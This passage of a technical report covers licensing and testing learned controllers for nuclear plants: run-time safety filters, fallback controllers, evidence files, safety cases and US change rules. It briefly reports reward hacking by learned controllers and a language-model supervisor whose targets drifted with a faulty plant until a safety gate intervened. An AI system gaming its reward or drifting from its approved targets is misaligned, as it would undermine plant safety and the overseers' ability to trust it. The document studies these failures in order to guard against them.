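4. Otherwise, send the closest command that meets this condition.

The constant α determines how fast the plant may approach the limit. Suppose the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 344 °C and α is 0.5 per second. At 340 °C, h is 4, so the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C a second. If the proposed rod movement would cause a rise of 3 °C a second, and the rise is proportional to rod speed, the filter cuts the speed by a third. At 343 °C it allows only 0.5 °C a second, and at the limit it allows no rise at all.

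The guarantee depends on the prediction in the second step. If the temperature rises 0.3 °C a second faster than predicted, it can settle 0.6 °C above the limit, because that is where the filter's correction balances the prediction error. The engineer can allow for this by lowering the filter's limit by 0.6 °C. A harder problem is that the actuators may be too slow for any command to meet the condition. Lin and colleagues list this problem and the difficulty of finding a suitable h among the main weaknesses of barrier functions.

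### Handing over to a simple controller

A supervisor can switch to a simpler, already verified controller instead of correcting commands. Grosvenor and colleagues trace this arrangement, known as Simplex, from computer control to aircraft and spacecraft. The supervisor predicts where the proposed command will take the plant by the next cycle. It allows the command if the simple controller could still keep the plant safe from there, and otherwise switches to the simple controller at once.

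The supervisor must hand over to the fallback early enough to keep the plant within its limits. If coolant temperature is rising at 0.5 °C per second and the fallback needs six seconds to reduce that rate steadily to zero, the temperature will rise another 1.5 °C after the handover. With a limit of 320 °C, the supervisor must hand over by 318.5 °C, and earlier still to allow for instrument error and the time between checks.

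The rules also need to cover returning control to the learned controller. If it regains control of the valve as soon as the temperature drops below 318.5 °C, control may switch back and forth every few seconds. The supervisor can instead wait until the plant has been in its normal range for several minutes. A PID fallback must also have a suitable accumulated error when it takes over, or the valve will jump.

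### Evidence from load following

*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, from October 2026, gives the most detailed results for a reactor. Its networks imitate an expert controller that calculates how much boron or fresh water to add. The balance of power between the top and bottom halves of the core must stay within five percentage points of a reference value.

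The safety check simulates the network's proposed sequence of additions for the next 30 minutes. If the balance stays within its limit throughout, the plant receives the network's command. Otherwise the expert calculates a new one. The table compares four versions of the network, each trained 20 times from different random starting points. "Unfamiliar" means that demand reverses direction at short notice, which never happened in training.

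| Test | Network alone | Network with safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar demand: 48-hour runs within the limit | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Unfamiliar demand: 48-hour runs within the limit | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% |
| Familiar demand that even the expert cannot follow safely: violation compared with the expert's | 1.2–1.4 times | About equal |
| Unfamiliar demand that even the expert cannot follow safely: violation compared with the expert's | 10–24 times | About equal |

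The safety check helps by far the most when demand is unfamiliar. It rejected about 1.6% of commands in familiar conditions and 3.1% in unfamiliar ones, so replacing a small share of commands prevented most of the failures.

In the last row, "about equal" means that the network with its safety check broke the limit by about as much as the expert did, so both would fail a gate. If the plant can't follow a schedule without breaking the limit, no filter can make that schedule safe, and the owner has to refuse it or let the plant fall behind it.

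The first two rows also show a weakness in the safety check, since the expert alone stayed within the limit in every run but the network with the check did not. A sequence can be safe for 30 minutes and still leave the plant in a state with no safe way forward. The usual remedy is to require each sequence to end in a region from which engineers know safe control can continue, but the researchers considered that region impossible to compute for their 22-variable model.

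The fallback isn't simple or fast either. A single calculation by the expert can take up to a minute, which may be acceptable for boron but is too slow for a governor that issues 20 commands a second. The check also relies on the simulation matching the plant, and the study reports no runs with a deliberate mismatch.

In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, a shorter paper on the work, the network only gives the expert a first guess, and the expert still calculates every command. Three of the four versions then stayed within the limit in all 1,000 runs, and the fourth did so in 99.6%. However, this arrangement saves only about 15% of the expert's computing time.

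According to the shorter study, accurate imitation does not ensure safety. Its most accurate network broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one did so in 2.2%. The difference may partly reflect luck in training, because over 20 trainings the more accurate design was also slightly safer. Either way, the gates should test whether the plant stays within its limits, not how closely the network copies its teacher.

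### A barrier filter on a small reactor

Park (2026), in *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, adds a barrier filter to a simulated small reactor that produces 160 megawatts of heat. A PID controller moves the rods, a controller trained with SAC adjusts the steam side, and a neural network that approximates the plant model predicts slow changes. The filter checks their combined command. It intervened in fewer than 2% of time steps in steady operation and about 15% in fast transients.

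Park reports zero safety violations, but the published evidence covers only one of the filter's three limits. That limit requires the heat flow at which steam would start to insulate the fuel to stay above 1.3 times the actual heat flow. The ratio never fell below 2.15, but it also stayed well above 1.3 for two other controllers tested without the filter, so this result is not evidence that the filter prevented any violations. The study gives no peak values for the other two limits, cladding temperature and the rate of power change.

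The published tracking results seem incompatible with the limit on power changes, which is 5% a minute. At that rate, the reactor needs four minutes to follow a 20% step, while the error shrinks steadily from 20% to zero. One such step would make the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) at least 3.3% over the 50-minute test, and the test had more than one. The filtered controller's reported root-mean-square error is 1.54%. Its largest error was 40.4%, twice the size of the step, which Park attributes to an aggressive response that the filter deliberately allows.

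Unless the study calculated the error in some unusual way, power must have changed much faster than 5% a minute. A unit error could explain this. The formula for h gives the limit as 0.05 with no unit of time, which would allow 5% a second in a simulator that counts in seconds.

The same formula takes the smallest of the three margins without scaling them. The margin on power change cannot exceed 0.05, so the cladding temperature has no effect on h until it is within 0.05 °C of its limit. Dividing each margin by its normal value, as suggested earlier for gates, would fix this.

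The filter also gets its predictions from the neural network that predicts slow changes and helped train the SAC controller. If that network's predictions about the plant are wrong, the controller and the filter may be wrong together. Park followed good practice by testing the controllers on a plant model with four parameters changed by 5 to 15%, but the study doesn't include the accuracy of the filter's predicted rates of change.

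### GURU's proposed reactor filter

Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU design for a microreactor avoids this shared weakness because a separate model checks the commands that its learned models propose. Before a proposed drum movement reaches the reactor, a simplified physics model simulates about 100 variations of it. The design discards any movement that would break a limit on reactivity or temperature, even if the learned models rank it highly. A conventional controller then takes over, and the system alerts a human supervisor.

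Their work on simulated teams of aircraft shows why a hard check matters. The controller weighs the distance between aircraft against other goals, and collisions could increase while the team got better at its mission.

GURU describes a prototype that plans the reactor's drum movements with simplified physics. It calls the step that rejects unsafe movements a "research target", so it provides no measurements of how well such a filter works on a reactor. Its plan to report the learned controller's results separately from those of the whole system is worth copying now.

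### A warning from a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026) shows in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* that a filter can work as designed and still cause trouble. A distillation column separates a mixture of two liquids. In Rosenthal's simulated column, a language model proposes new purity targets every five minutes, and conventional controllers try to reach them. The filter runs each proposal 30 minutes ahead on a copy of the simulated plant and checks nine limits. If a proposal fails, the filter substitutes the last target it accepted.

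The filter blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because its upper limit for the top product, 99% purity, was also the normal target. After most disturbances the conventional controllers settled a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a percentage point above 99%, so the filter treated normal operation as a violation.

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal with the normal target | 318 |
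| Replaced the normal target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because the filter had not yet accepted any target | 51 |

At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal. In three of the five scenarios at normal conditions, the filter blocked 11 of every 12 proposals. The language model had almost no influence on those runs, and the results were identical for every random seed. A tester who looked only at the plant's behavior would have credited the language model with results that the filter produced.

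The filter did limit the effects of a serious fault. In some runs, the language model moved its target along with the drifting plant instead of bringing the plant back to the normal target. At the worst-affected operating point, the filter cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.8. But it accepted the early steps of the drift because each looked safe on its own. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, so it held the column at a wrong setting. None of the runs checked for recovery returned to the normal target within the 60 minutes simulated, with or without the filter.

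Adding one sentence to the language model's instructions reduced the number of runs that drifted from six in ten to none in ten. Rosenthal also suggests moving the target away from the limit, judging the first proposal more leniently and choosing a substitute that can restore the target, but has not tested these changes. The rates come from one author's preprint about a simulated chemical process, so they do not carry over to a reactor. A nuclear owner could easily make the same mistake with a power or pressure limit.

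### Gates for the controller, filter and fallback

The learned controller and its filter will act on the plant together, so the combination has to pass every gate from the earlier sections. Searches for weak points must also target the combination, because a disturbance that is harmless to the controller alone may cause repeated switching when the filter is added. The tester should also run the learned controller without its filter and report the result, even if no gate applies to it.

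The fallback needs its own complete set of tests. It will take over when the plant is already disturbed, so the tests must include runs that start from disturbed states as well as from steady operation. The tester can record the plant's state at each handover and start fallback runs from those states, and from the most difficult states in which the rules allow a handover. The plant's existing PID governor is a natural fallback, but its years of good service don't show that it can recover from a state that only the learned controller would create.

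The filter's limit must be above the power reached in normal operation and low enough to keep peak power within the gate. In the worked example, the gate on peak reactor power was 104%. If normal control lets power reach 101%, and power can rise another 0.8 points after the filter acts, the limit must lie between 101% and 103.2%. If the lower bound ever exceeds the upper one, no limit can both leave normal operation alone and keep power within the gate. A simple test, which Rosenthal's column would have failed immediately, is to run the plant's existing governor with the filter in normal operation and require zero interventions.

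The filter's reliability limits how often it can be needed. Suppose a plant makes 7,300 load changes in ten years and the owner claims fewer than one broken gate in that time. If 299 clean runs put the filter's failure rate below 1% when it has to act, it can be needed in at most 100 of those load changes, or about 1.4%. To support that figure at 95% confidence, the tester needs 218 random load changes in which the filter never acts. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

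The tester should count load changes, not individual commands. At 20 commands a second, one 30-second handover replaces 600 commands but is a single demand on the filter. Park's figure of 15% of time steps in fast transients therefore can't be compared with the 1.4% here, though a filter that acts that often during transients would probably exceed 1.4%.

A recovery gate can reuse the tracking requirement:

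always (filter acts → eventually within 30 s, always for 60 s, |P − L| ≤ 5 MW)

In DTAF's turbine model, a governor that sets the valve correctly reduces a 24-megawatt gap to 5 megawatts in about five seconds, so a competent fallback can pass. For slower variables, the time limit could come from the plant's technical specifications. The fallback should aim for the plant's approved target, not the last command the filter accepted.

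Some tests should start with an unsafe command, before the filter has accepted any. Others should stop the filter's computer or make the filter's sensors stick, including any it shares with the controller.

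## Judging the result and keeping the approval valid

After the tests, a reviewer should be able to decide whether the controller passes by comparing the recorded results with the recorded thresholds. The reviewer also needs to check that the results agree with each other. The approval holds only while the controller and the plant remain as they were in the tests, so the owner needs rules for reopening it.

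Ibrahim and Lim report that the SAC governor passed every DTAF gate, while the tuned PID and fuzzy governors failed gates in the hardest scenarios, particularly the cascading fault and the combined scenario. They show the outcomes as a coloured grid but print no table of unsafe times, severity scores or overshoots, so readers can't recalculate a pass, though they can still compare the paper's statements with one another.

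### Contradictions in DTAF's results

| Subject | Statement | Conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| SAC governor at 80% power | Mean CRS of about 0.78 | "Near-unity" CRS at both power levels; all gates passed at both |
| PID and fuzzy governors | Failed gates in the hardest scenarios | "Uniform pass/fail outcomes" |
| The gates | Unsafe time, TSS, GLFI and overshoot | Response speed, control efficiency and precision; elsewhere trip avoidance, steady-state error and ramp compliance |

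The first row matters most. The portfolio rule requires a mean CRS of at least 0.90, so the score of 0.78 at 80% power is a fail even if the governor passed the four gates in every scenario. The score comes from a supplementary check in which Ibrahim and Lim ran all eight scenarios with three random seeds at each of two power levels. They label this check as non-licensing evidence, and the main verdict at full power doesn't depend on it. In the same check, the SAC governor scored about 0.95 at full power. But Ibrahim and Lim also claim a full pass at 80% power in their summary, even though the only score they publish for that level is below the threshold.

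Both statements could be true if the summary refers to separate single runs at 80% power with a mean of at least 0.90. If those runs used one of the three seeds, the other two seeds would have to average 0.72 or less for the overall mean to be 0.78. A governor that sensitive to the seed would need investigation. If the seeds change nothing, as expected with a deterministic simulator and a frozen network, the single runs also scored 0.78 and failed. Ibrahim and Lim do not explain what the seeds change.

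Unsafe runs could explain the drop from 0.95 to 0.78. A run that spends any time outside a safety bound loses 0.40, so ten such runs out of 24 would be enough. Rougher transients in every run could also cause a drop of this size. The SAC governor's median lowest frequency was slightly better at 80% power, so deeper frequency dips are not an obvious explanation.

The phrase "uniform pass/fail outcomes" presumably means that all three governors passed in the supplementary check. The CRS formula, which weights safety, severity, valve effort and tracking, rules this out. A run that passes every gate has no unsafe time, so it earns the full 0.40 for safety. Its GLFI is at least 0.90, which earns at least 0.15 × 0.90. In the worst case, the severity and effort terms contribute nothing:

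lowest passing CRS = 0.40 + 0 + 0 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.535

Ibrahim and Lim report that the PID and fuzzy governors averaged below 0.3 at full power and about 0.25 at 80%. At an average of 0.3, at most 13 of a governor's 24 runs could have passed.

These averages also conflict with the main verdict. If the PID governor had failed only the cascading fault and the combined scenario, its six passes would give it a mean of at least 6 × 0.535 / 8, or 0.40, even with zero scores in both failures. An average below 0.3 therefore means it failed more than the two hardest scenarios, at least in the supplementary check. This calculation assumes that every term of the CRS stays between 0 and 1, as the paper states. If the code lets a term go negative, one very bad run could pull the average below this minimum.

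For comparison, the governor that never moves its valve scored 0.87 on a load step in the earlier check of bad governors, which assumed that frequency and rotor speed stayed nominal. An optimizer is unlikely to tune a PID controller to perform much worse than no control at all, so an error in the scoring, the baseline or the simulator seems more likely.

Ibrahim and Lim conclude that the SAC governor satisfies the gates "whenever the safe envelope is achievable", but their decision rule has no such exception. If the governor passed all eight scenarios, the qualification is unnecessary. If it failed one in which they considered the envelope unachievable, the rule still disqualifies it.

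The files needed to settle these questions should already exist, because the paper's list of evidence includes a table of metrics for each scenario, the raw recordings, the saved networks and the configuration files. The metrics for the single runs at both power levels take up only 48 rows (eight scenarios, three governors, two power levels), and those for the supplementary check take up 144. An auditor could apply the gates to those rows in an afternoon and use the recordings to check any row that looked wrong. Until that is done, the auditor should record the SAC governor's result at 80% power as a fail on the published evidence and its result at full power as unconfirmed.

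### What the baselines contribute

Comparing a controller with others cannot show that it is safe. If three governors let the turbine overspeed by 8%, 9% and 12%, the first is the best but still fails a 5% gate. If all three keep overspeed below 3%, they all pass, whatever their ranking.

Baselines help with the separate decision of whether to use a learned controller at all. Ibrahim and Lim argue that a learned controller that only matches a mediocre conventional one would not justify the licensing risk, which is a good reason to tune the conventional one properly. If a well-tuned PID controller passes every gate, the owner may not need a neural network.

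DTAF's baselines may be weaker than the paper claims. The fuzzy governor's printed rules don't move the valve when the error is small and steady, and the published scaling counts any error up to 0.75 as small. If the error is in hertz, the grid frequency could stay 0.75 Hz low indefinitely without the governor responding, while the SAC governor's training reward counts only 0.02 Hz as calm. The optimizer could adjust the scaling but not the rules, and even the smallest scale it could choose leaves a dead zone of 0.25.

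The published settings are also suspiciously round. The PID gains are 1.800, 0.300 and 0.050, and the fuzzy scales are 1.50, 0.80 and 0.35. An optimizer that searches a continuous range rarely stops at such numbers. Ibrahim and Lim may have rounded them, or these may be the settings from before the tuning. A reviewer could tell which from the optimizer's log.

The governors may also not have had the same information as the SAC network, which receives reactor power, fuel temperature, frequency and turbine speed. Each conventional governor works from one error and its changes over time, so the network could perform better because of its extra measurements. Adding the same measurements to a PID controller, for example by moving the valve as soon as demand changes, would separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of the learned control.

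Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, give another reason to question an overwhelming win by a learned controller. They compared four deep reinforcement-learning controllers with a classical one on problems that included marine vehicles and flying robots, using the same rules for tuning and computing time. The classical controller remained competitive in accuracy and reliability under several conditions. The learned controllers did better in some cases with nonlinear or uncertain behavior, and they stayed stable when actuator limits combined with unmodelled dynamics made the classical controller unstable. DTAF's printed turbine model is mostly a pair of simple lags, a kind of plant that a tuned PID controller normally handles well.

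### Explanations as evidence

Ibrahim and Lim support their verdict with explanations of the network's actions. One is the local linear model mentioned earlier, which imitates the network near a chosen plant state:

command ≈ c + w₁ × Δx₁ + w₂ × Δx₂ + …

Here c is the network's command at that state, each Δx is a small change in one input, and each weight w shows how strongly the command responds to that change. An analyst can find the weights by changing the inputs slightly many times and fitting the formula to the network's commands.

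The formula is reliable only close to the chosen state. The toy network used earlier to explain verifiers, y = 2x − ReLU(2x − 1), has a slope of 2 when x is below 0.5 and 0 when x is above it. A local formula fitted at x = 0.4 predicts 1.6 at x = 0.8, but the network outputs 1. Ibrahim and Lim do not report how well their formula fits or how far from the chosen state it holds.

Individual weights can also mislead when inputs change together. The formula for the SAC governor has a large negative weight on reactor power and a large positive one on fuel temperature. Ibrahim and Lim interpret this as a governor that "rapidly unloads when thermal inertia rises", but the positive weight means hotter fuel increases the valve command. In their thermal model, 100 megawatts more reactor power eventually makes the fuel 55 °C hotter. After scaling, the power input rises by 0.10 and the temperature input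 by 0.055. With invented weights of −1 on power and +1 on temperature, the command falls by 0.045. With −1 and +2, it rises by 0.01, so the governor increases the load instead of reducing it. A more basic problem is that neither input can respond to the valve in the printed equations.

A second explanation compares the three governors' commands at moments of high risk. The SAC governor makes the gentlest movements, especially between about 4.0 and 4.06 seconds, while the others are at their limits. That interval contains about two of the 12,000 commands in a run. The earliest load change with a published time starts at 60 seconds, so unless the plot counts time from the start of a disturbance, it is unclear what was happening at four seconds. Gentle movement also isn't always safer, because the governor should close the valve as fast as it can when a turbine suddenly loses its load.

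Explanations are more useful when a reviewer treats them as predictions. If the local model shows that the governor responds to fuel temperature, the tester can raise that reading by 10 °C, hold the other inputs constant and see whether the valve moves as predicted. A wrong prediction discredits the explanation, while a correct one may reveal a fault, such as dependence on a sensor that the plant does not maintain to a suitable standard. Neither result can overturn a gate failure or improve a marginal pass.

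### The evidence file

The owner needs a file from which someone else can reproduce the verdict. For a learned controller, it should contain at least:

1. The thresholds, decision rules and lists of scenarios, with proof that they existed before the tests.
2. The frozen weights and the program that runs them, including the scaling of inputs and limits on commands.
3. The simulator, its configuration and the versions of all supporting software.
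4. Complete recordings of every run, including failed and abandoned ones.
5. The training history, including the reward, the random seeds and the method of choosing the final network.
6. The report of an independent rerun.

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps link these items. Changing a single weight changes the code. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for exchanging licensing documents between AI agents, uses hashes to make later tampering detectable. A hash doesn't prove when someone created a file, so the owner should give the regulator the hashes of the thresholds and weights before the first test. The plant should check the weights' hash each time the controller starts.

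Ibrahim and Lim describe much of such a file, including configuration records locked with hashes. They save both the highest-scoring network and the last one from training, but do not state which produced the published results. Their two lists of evidence also place the best network in different folders, although they describe the file locations as stable. These faults are small, but they could lead an engineer to install the wrong network.

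Ibrahim and Lim share DTAF's code, trained weights and raw results only on request, so an independent rerun depends on the people whose work it would check. An owner may have good reasons to keep a plant model confidential, but can still give it to the regulator and an independent tester.

The independent tester should first rerun the supplied code to check the records, then test at least part of the plant model against a separately written version, which can expose mistakes in the code. Different computers may give slightly different results, so the tester needs a tolerance. In an example from NRC comments on guidance for plant changes, a calculation was moved from a mainframe to a workstation, and the results always differed by less than 1%. They counted as essentially the same because the difference was within the calculation's margin of error. The tester needs to take more care near a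 gate's threshold, because a 1% difference could raise a recorded overshoot from 4.98% to 5.03% and change the verdict if the limit is 5%.

### From gate results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, propose a method for building one, called AMLAS-RL. It adapts an existing method for machine learning and has six stages:

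1. Define the learned component's role and its share of the system's safety requirements.
2. Translate these into requirements that the developers can implement.
3. Write a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests and a separate verification plan.
4. Train the controller, record the design choices and run the developers' tests.
5. Have an independent team carry out the verification plan.
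6. Test the controller in the complete system and record its failures.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument that connects the evidence to the requirements. The developers do not see the verification plan while they work. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. DTAF provides material for the second and fourth stages, but it has no independent team and no verification plan hidden from the developers.

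Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
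| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but then missed two of its three requirements in the verifiers' targeted trials. An owner who relied only on random trials would have approved it. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage to revise the plans.

The example also shows how easily an argument can go wrong even with a good method. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average, so some missions in the first two rows may have exceeded it. The 60.2% success rate is also weak evidence that the true rate is at least 60%, because a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would have more than a one-in-five chance of doing at least that well in 1,000 trials. In the formal requirements, the printed codes for "reached the goal" and "collided" are swapped, so read literally,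 the requirements demand a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team ran the correct version, but someone needs to check this for a safety case.

The top claim for a governor might be that it keeps the plant within its limits during load changes between 50% and 100% power. Gate results directly support only one of the claims on which this top claim depends.

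| Claim | Support from gate results | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The governor met the thresholds in the listed runs | Direct | Complete records and an independent rerun |
| The thresholds protect the plant | None | Derivation from plant limits |
| The runs represent service | None | Event list and operating profile |
| The simulator predicts the plant | None | Comparison with plant measurements |
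| The installed governor is the one tested | None | Hashes and hardware tests |
| A failed governor causes only events already analysed | Little | Failure analysis and independent protection |
| The governor remains acceptable | None | Change control and monitoring |

The table should make it harder to treat a long list of passed tests as an answer to every question. The AI Now Institute describes the purpose of licensing as reasoning about a plant's safety, exploring trade-offs and explaining why the plant is safe. Test results without an argument do very little of this.

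### Why fix the gates, and why not

With fixed gates, the developer knows what the controller has to achieve, and two reviewers with the same recordings should reach the same verdict. The strongest reason to fix the gates is to limit later bargaining. After two years of development, an overshoot of 5.1% looks close enough to a 5% limit, and everyone involved may have a reason to accept it. If the threshold is already on record with the regulator, the owner has to change it openly and justify the change.

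Similar pressure exists at the national level. The AI Now Institute argues that the AI industry's demand for electricity is driving efforts to loosen long-established nuclear safety thresholds without well-tested replacements. A plant's gates cannot prevent a change in national rules, but a dated record at least shows whether a threshold changed because of new evidence or a deadline.

Fixed numbers can also be wrong or out of date. According to Power Magazine, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to let applicants offer alternatives to fixed numerical limits, many of which reflect what was known when the agency wrote them. DTAF's 49 Hz threshold shows that a new number can be wrong from the start. Neither case justifies changing a threshold to let a particular controller pass, so the owner should run the full retest described earlier after any correction.

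A harder objection is that developers will optimize for the test. Imrie and colleagues warn about reward hacking, in which a network earns a high reward through behavior that nobody wanted. Their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could satisfy the reward but damage the goods it carries. Developers can do something similar with gates by keeping the network that scores best on the known scenarios. Testing on hidden scenarios makes this harder but doesn't fix a weak metric.

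One remedy is to let the reviewer reject a controller that passes every gate, with written reasons, but not accept one that fails. Developers might complain that this makes the outcome less predictable, but that seems acceptable if it lets the reviewer stop a governor that satisfies every formula while wearing out its valve. The reviewer can then add a gate based on the reason for the rejection, so that the next developer knows about it.

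### Changes under 10 CFR 50.59

In the United States, the rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the owner of an operating plant can make a change without asking the NRC first. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, gives its text as of July 9, 2026. The owner can proceed without a licence amendment only if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. An amendment is necessary if the change would:

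- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analysed accident occurs, or in how likely equipment important to safety is to malfunction;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction of such equipment with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against the release of radioactivity;
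- depart from a method of evaluation described in the plant's safety analysis report.

The first four criteria form the first two items, the next two form the third, and the last two have an item each.

Replacing a PID governor with a neural network could meet several of these criteria. In the earlier invented example, the new governor raised the number of upsets from one in ten years to one a year. If those upsets count as accidents in the plant's safety analysis, the increase is far more than minimal. A network that moves both the steam valve and the control rods might create a new type of accident. The last criterion may also apply if the owner repeats the safety analysis with a new simulator, unless the NRC has approved that method for the purpose.

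The rule also covers tests and experiments that the safety analysis report does not describe, if they use plant equipment outside its design bases or in a way that is inconsistent with the report. An owner should therefore check a limited trial of the learned governor against the same criteria before the governor moves a real valve.

If the owner concludes that no amendment is necessary, it must record its reasons in writing. It keeps records of plant changes at least until the operating licence ends, and sends the NRC a brief report at least every 24 months. The regulator could therefore first learn about a retrained governor almost two years after its installation. To avoid an unpleasant discussion then, an owner could agree in advance to report any new weights before using them.

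The text's definition of a change includes modifications that affect how the plant performs or controls a design function, though it does not mention neural networks. Retraining a governor can have such an effect even if the valve and the computer stay the same. Plants licensed under the newer Part 53 follow separate rules, which begin with a similar definition in eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval*.

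These rules may soon change. The NRC announced a broad revision on July 1, 2026. The proposed text, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, covers eight parts of the regulations. Power Magazine describes two relevant changes to 50.59. Owners could use estimates of core damage frequency and large radioactive releases, together with safety margins and layers of protection, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also change some of their analysis methods without prior approval if they followed an NRC-approved programme for checking simulators and their uncertainty.

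The first option could make it easier to install a learned governor, because reliable protection keeps the estimated core damage frequency low even if the governor causes more upsets. The owner should still count the upsets separately. The second would shift the regulator's attention from each simulator to the process behind it. That may work well for a mature programme, but a reviewer would find a vacuous gate like DTAF's fuel limit only by examining the equations. The NRC was aiming to consider a final version of the 50.59 revision around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The revision was evidently not final when FedScoop reported on the final rule about reusing federal test data, because the NRC was then calling that rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order.

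### What reopens the approval

Some changes require new tests even if they don't require a licence amendment. The owner can list these changes in the safety case before the controller enters service.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every result for the controller | All gates, searches and proofs, with fresh held-out scenarios |
| New fuel design | The simulator's reactor model and possibly the plant's limits | Simulator validation, then all gates |
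| New sensor | Instrument error, noise and delay | Threshold calculations, sensor-fault scenarios and hardware tests |
| Revised plant limit | Every threshold derived from it | Comparison with stored recordings, then a new search for weak points |
| Larger or more frequent load changes | The operating profile | Random runs from the new profile |

Retraining with the same data and settings still requires a full set of tests, because a different random seed can produce a different network. A small correction to the weights also requires the full set, because nobody can tell from the weights which plant states the correction affects.

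A new sensor can turn a pass into a fail without any change to the controller. In the earlier example, the gate on reactor power was 109 − 3 − 2, or 104%. If the new sensor's error is four points instead of three, the gate drops to 103%, and a controller whose highest recorded peak was 103.5% no longer passes. Stored recordings make this check quick, but the earlier search for weak points needs repeating because it may have concentrated on a different gate.

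The NRC comments on guidance do not treat adopting a new fuel design as maintenance. Ordinary refuelling is less of a problem if the owner planned for it. The reactor's response to temperature varies as the fuel ages and from one core to the next. If the tests covered a stated range of responses, the owner can keep the approval by checking that each new core falls within that range. An owner who tested only one value has to reconsider whether the approval still holds at every refuelling.

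### Monitoring in service

Monitoring may show that the approval is no longer valid even when nobody has knowingly changed anything. For example, a valve may start to stick, a sensor may drift, or the grid operator may begin to ask for faster ramps. In the last stage of AMLAS-RL, the team logs erroneous behavior. Imrie and colleagues note that for reinforcement learning this log has to cover sequences of states, because the cause of a failure may occur many steps earlier.

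A governor's log should include its inputs and commands, the plant's response and every action by the run-time filter. After each load change, a program can calculate the same metrics and margins as in the tests and check whether the inputs stayed within the tested ranges. An input outside those ranges is a reason for a new test, even if the governor handled it well.

The owner can use the same recordings to check the simulator. An engineer replays the load change in the simulator and compares the simulated peak with the real one. The worked example allowed for a simulated peak up to two points too low. If it is three points too low, the allowance is too small and the gate is too loose, even if the plant never came near a limit.

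The reliability claim needs its own trigger for withdrawal. Suppose the owner claimed fewer than one broken gate in ten years. If failures occur independently at an average rate of one in ten years, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. One failure in that year could be bad luck but still requires an investigation. After two, the owner should withdraw the claim and return control to the conventional governor until the cause is found.

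Filter interventions give an earlier warning than gate failures because they should happen more often. In the earlier example, the filter was allowed to act in at most 1.4% of load changes, or about ten times a year for a plant that makes 730. If it acts 30 times in a year, the plant may still have met every limit, but the filter acted at about three times the rate assumed in the safety case.
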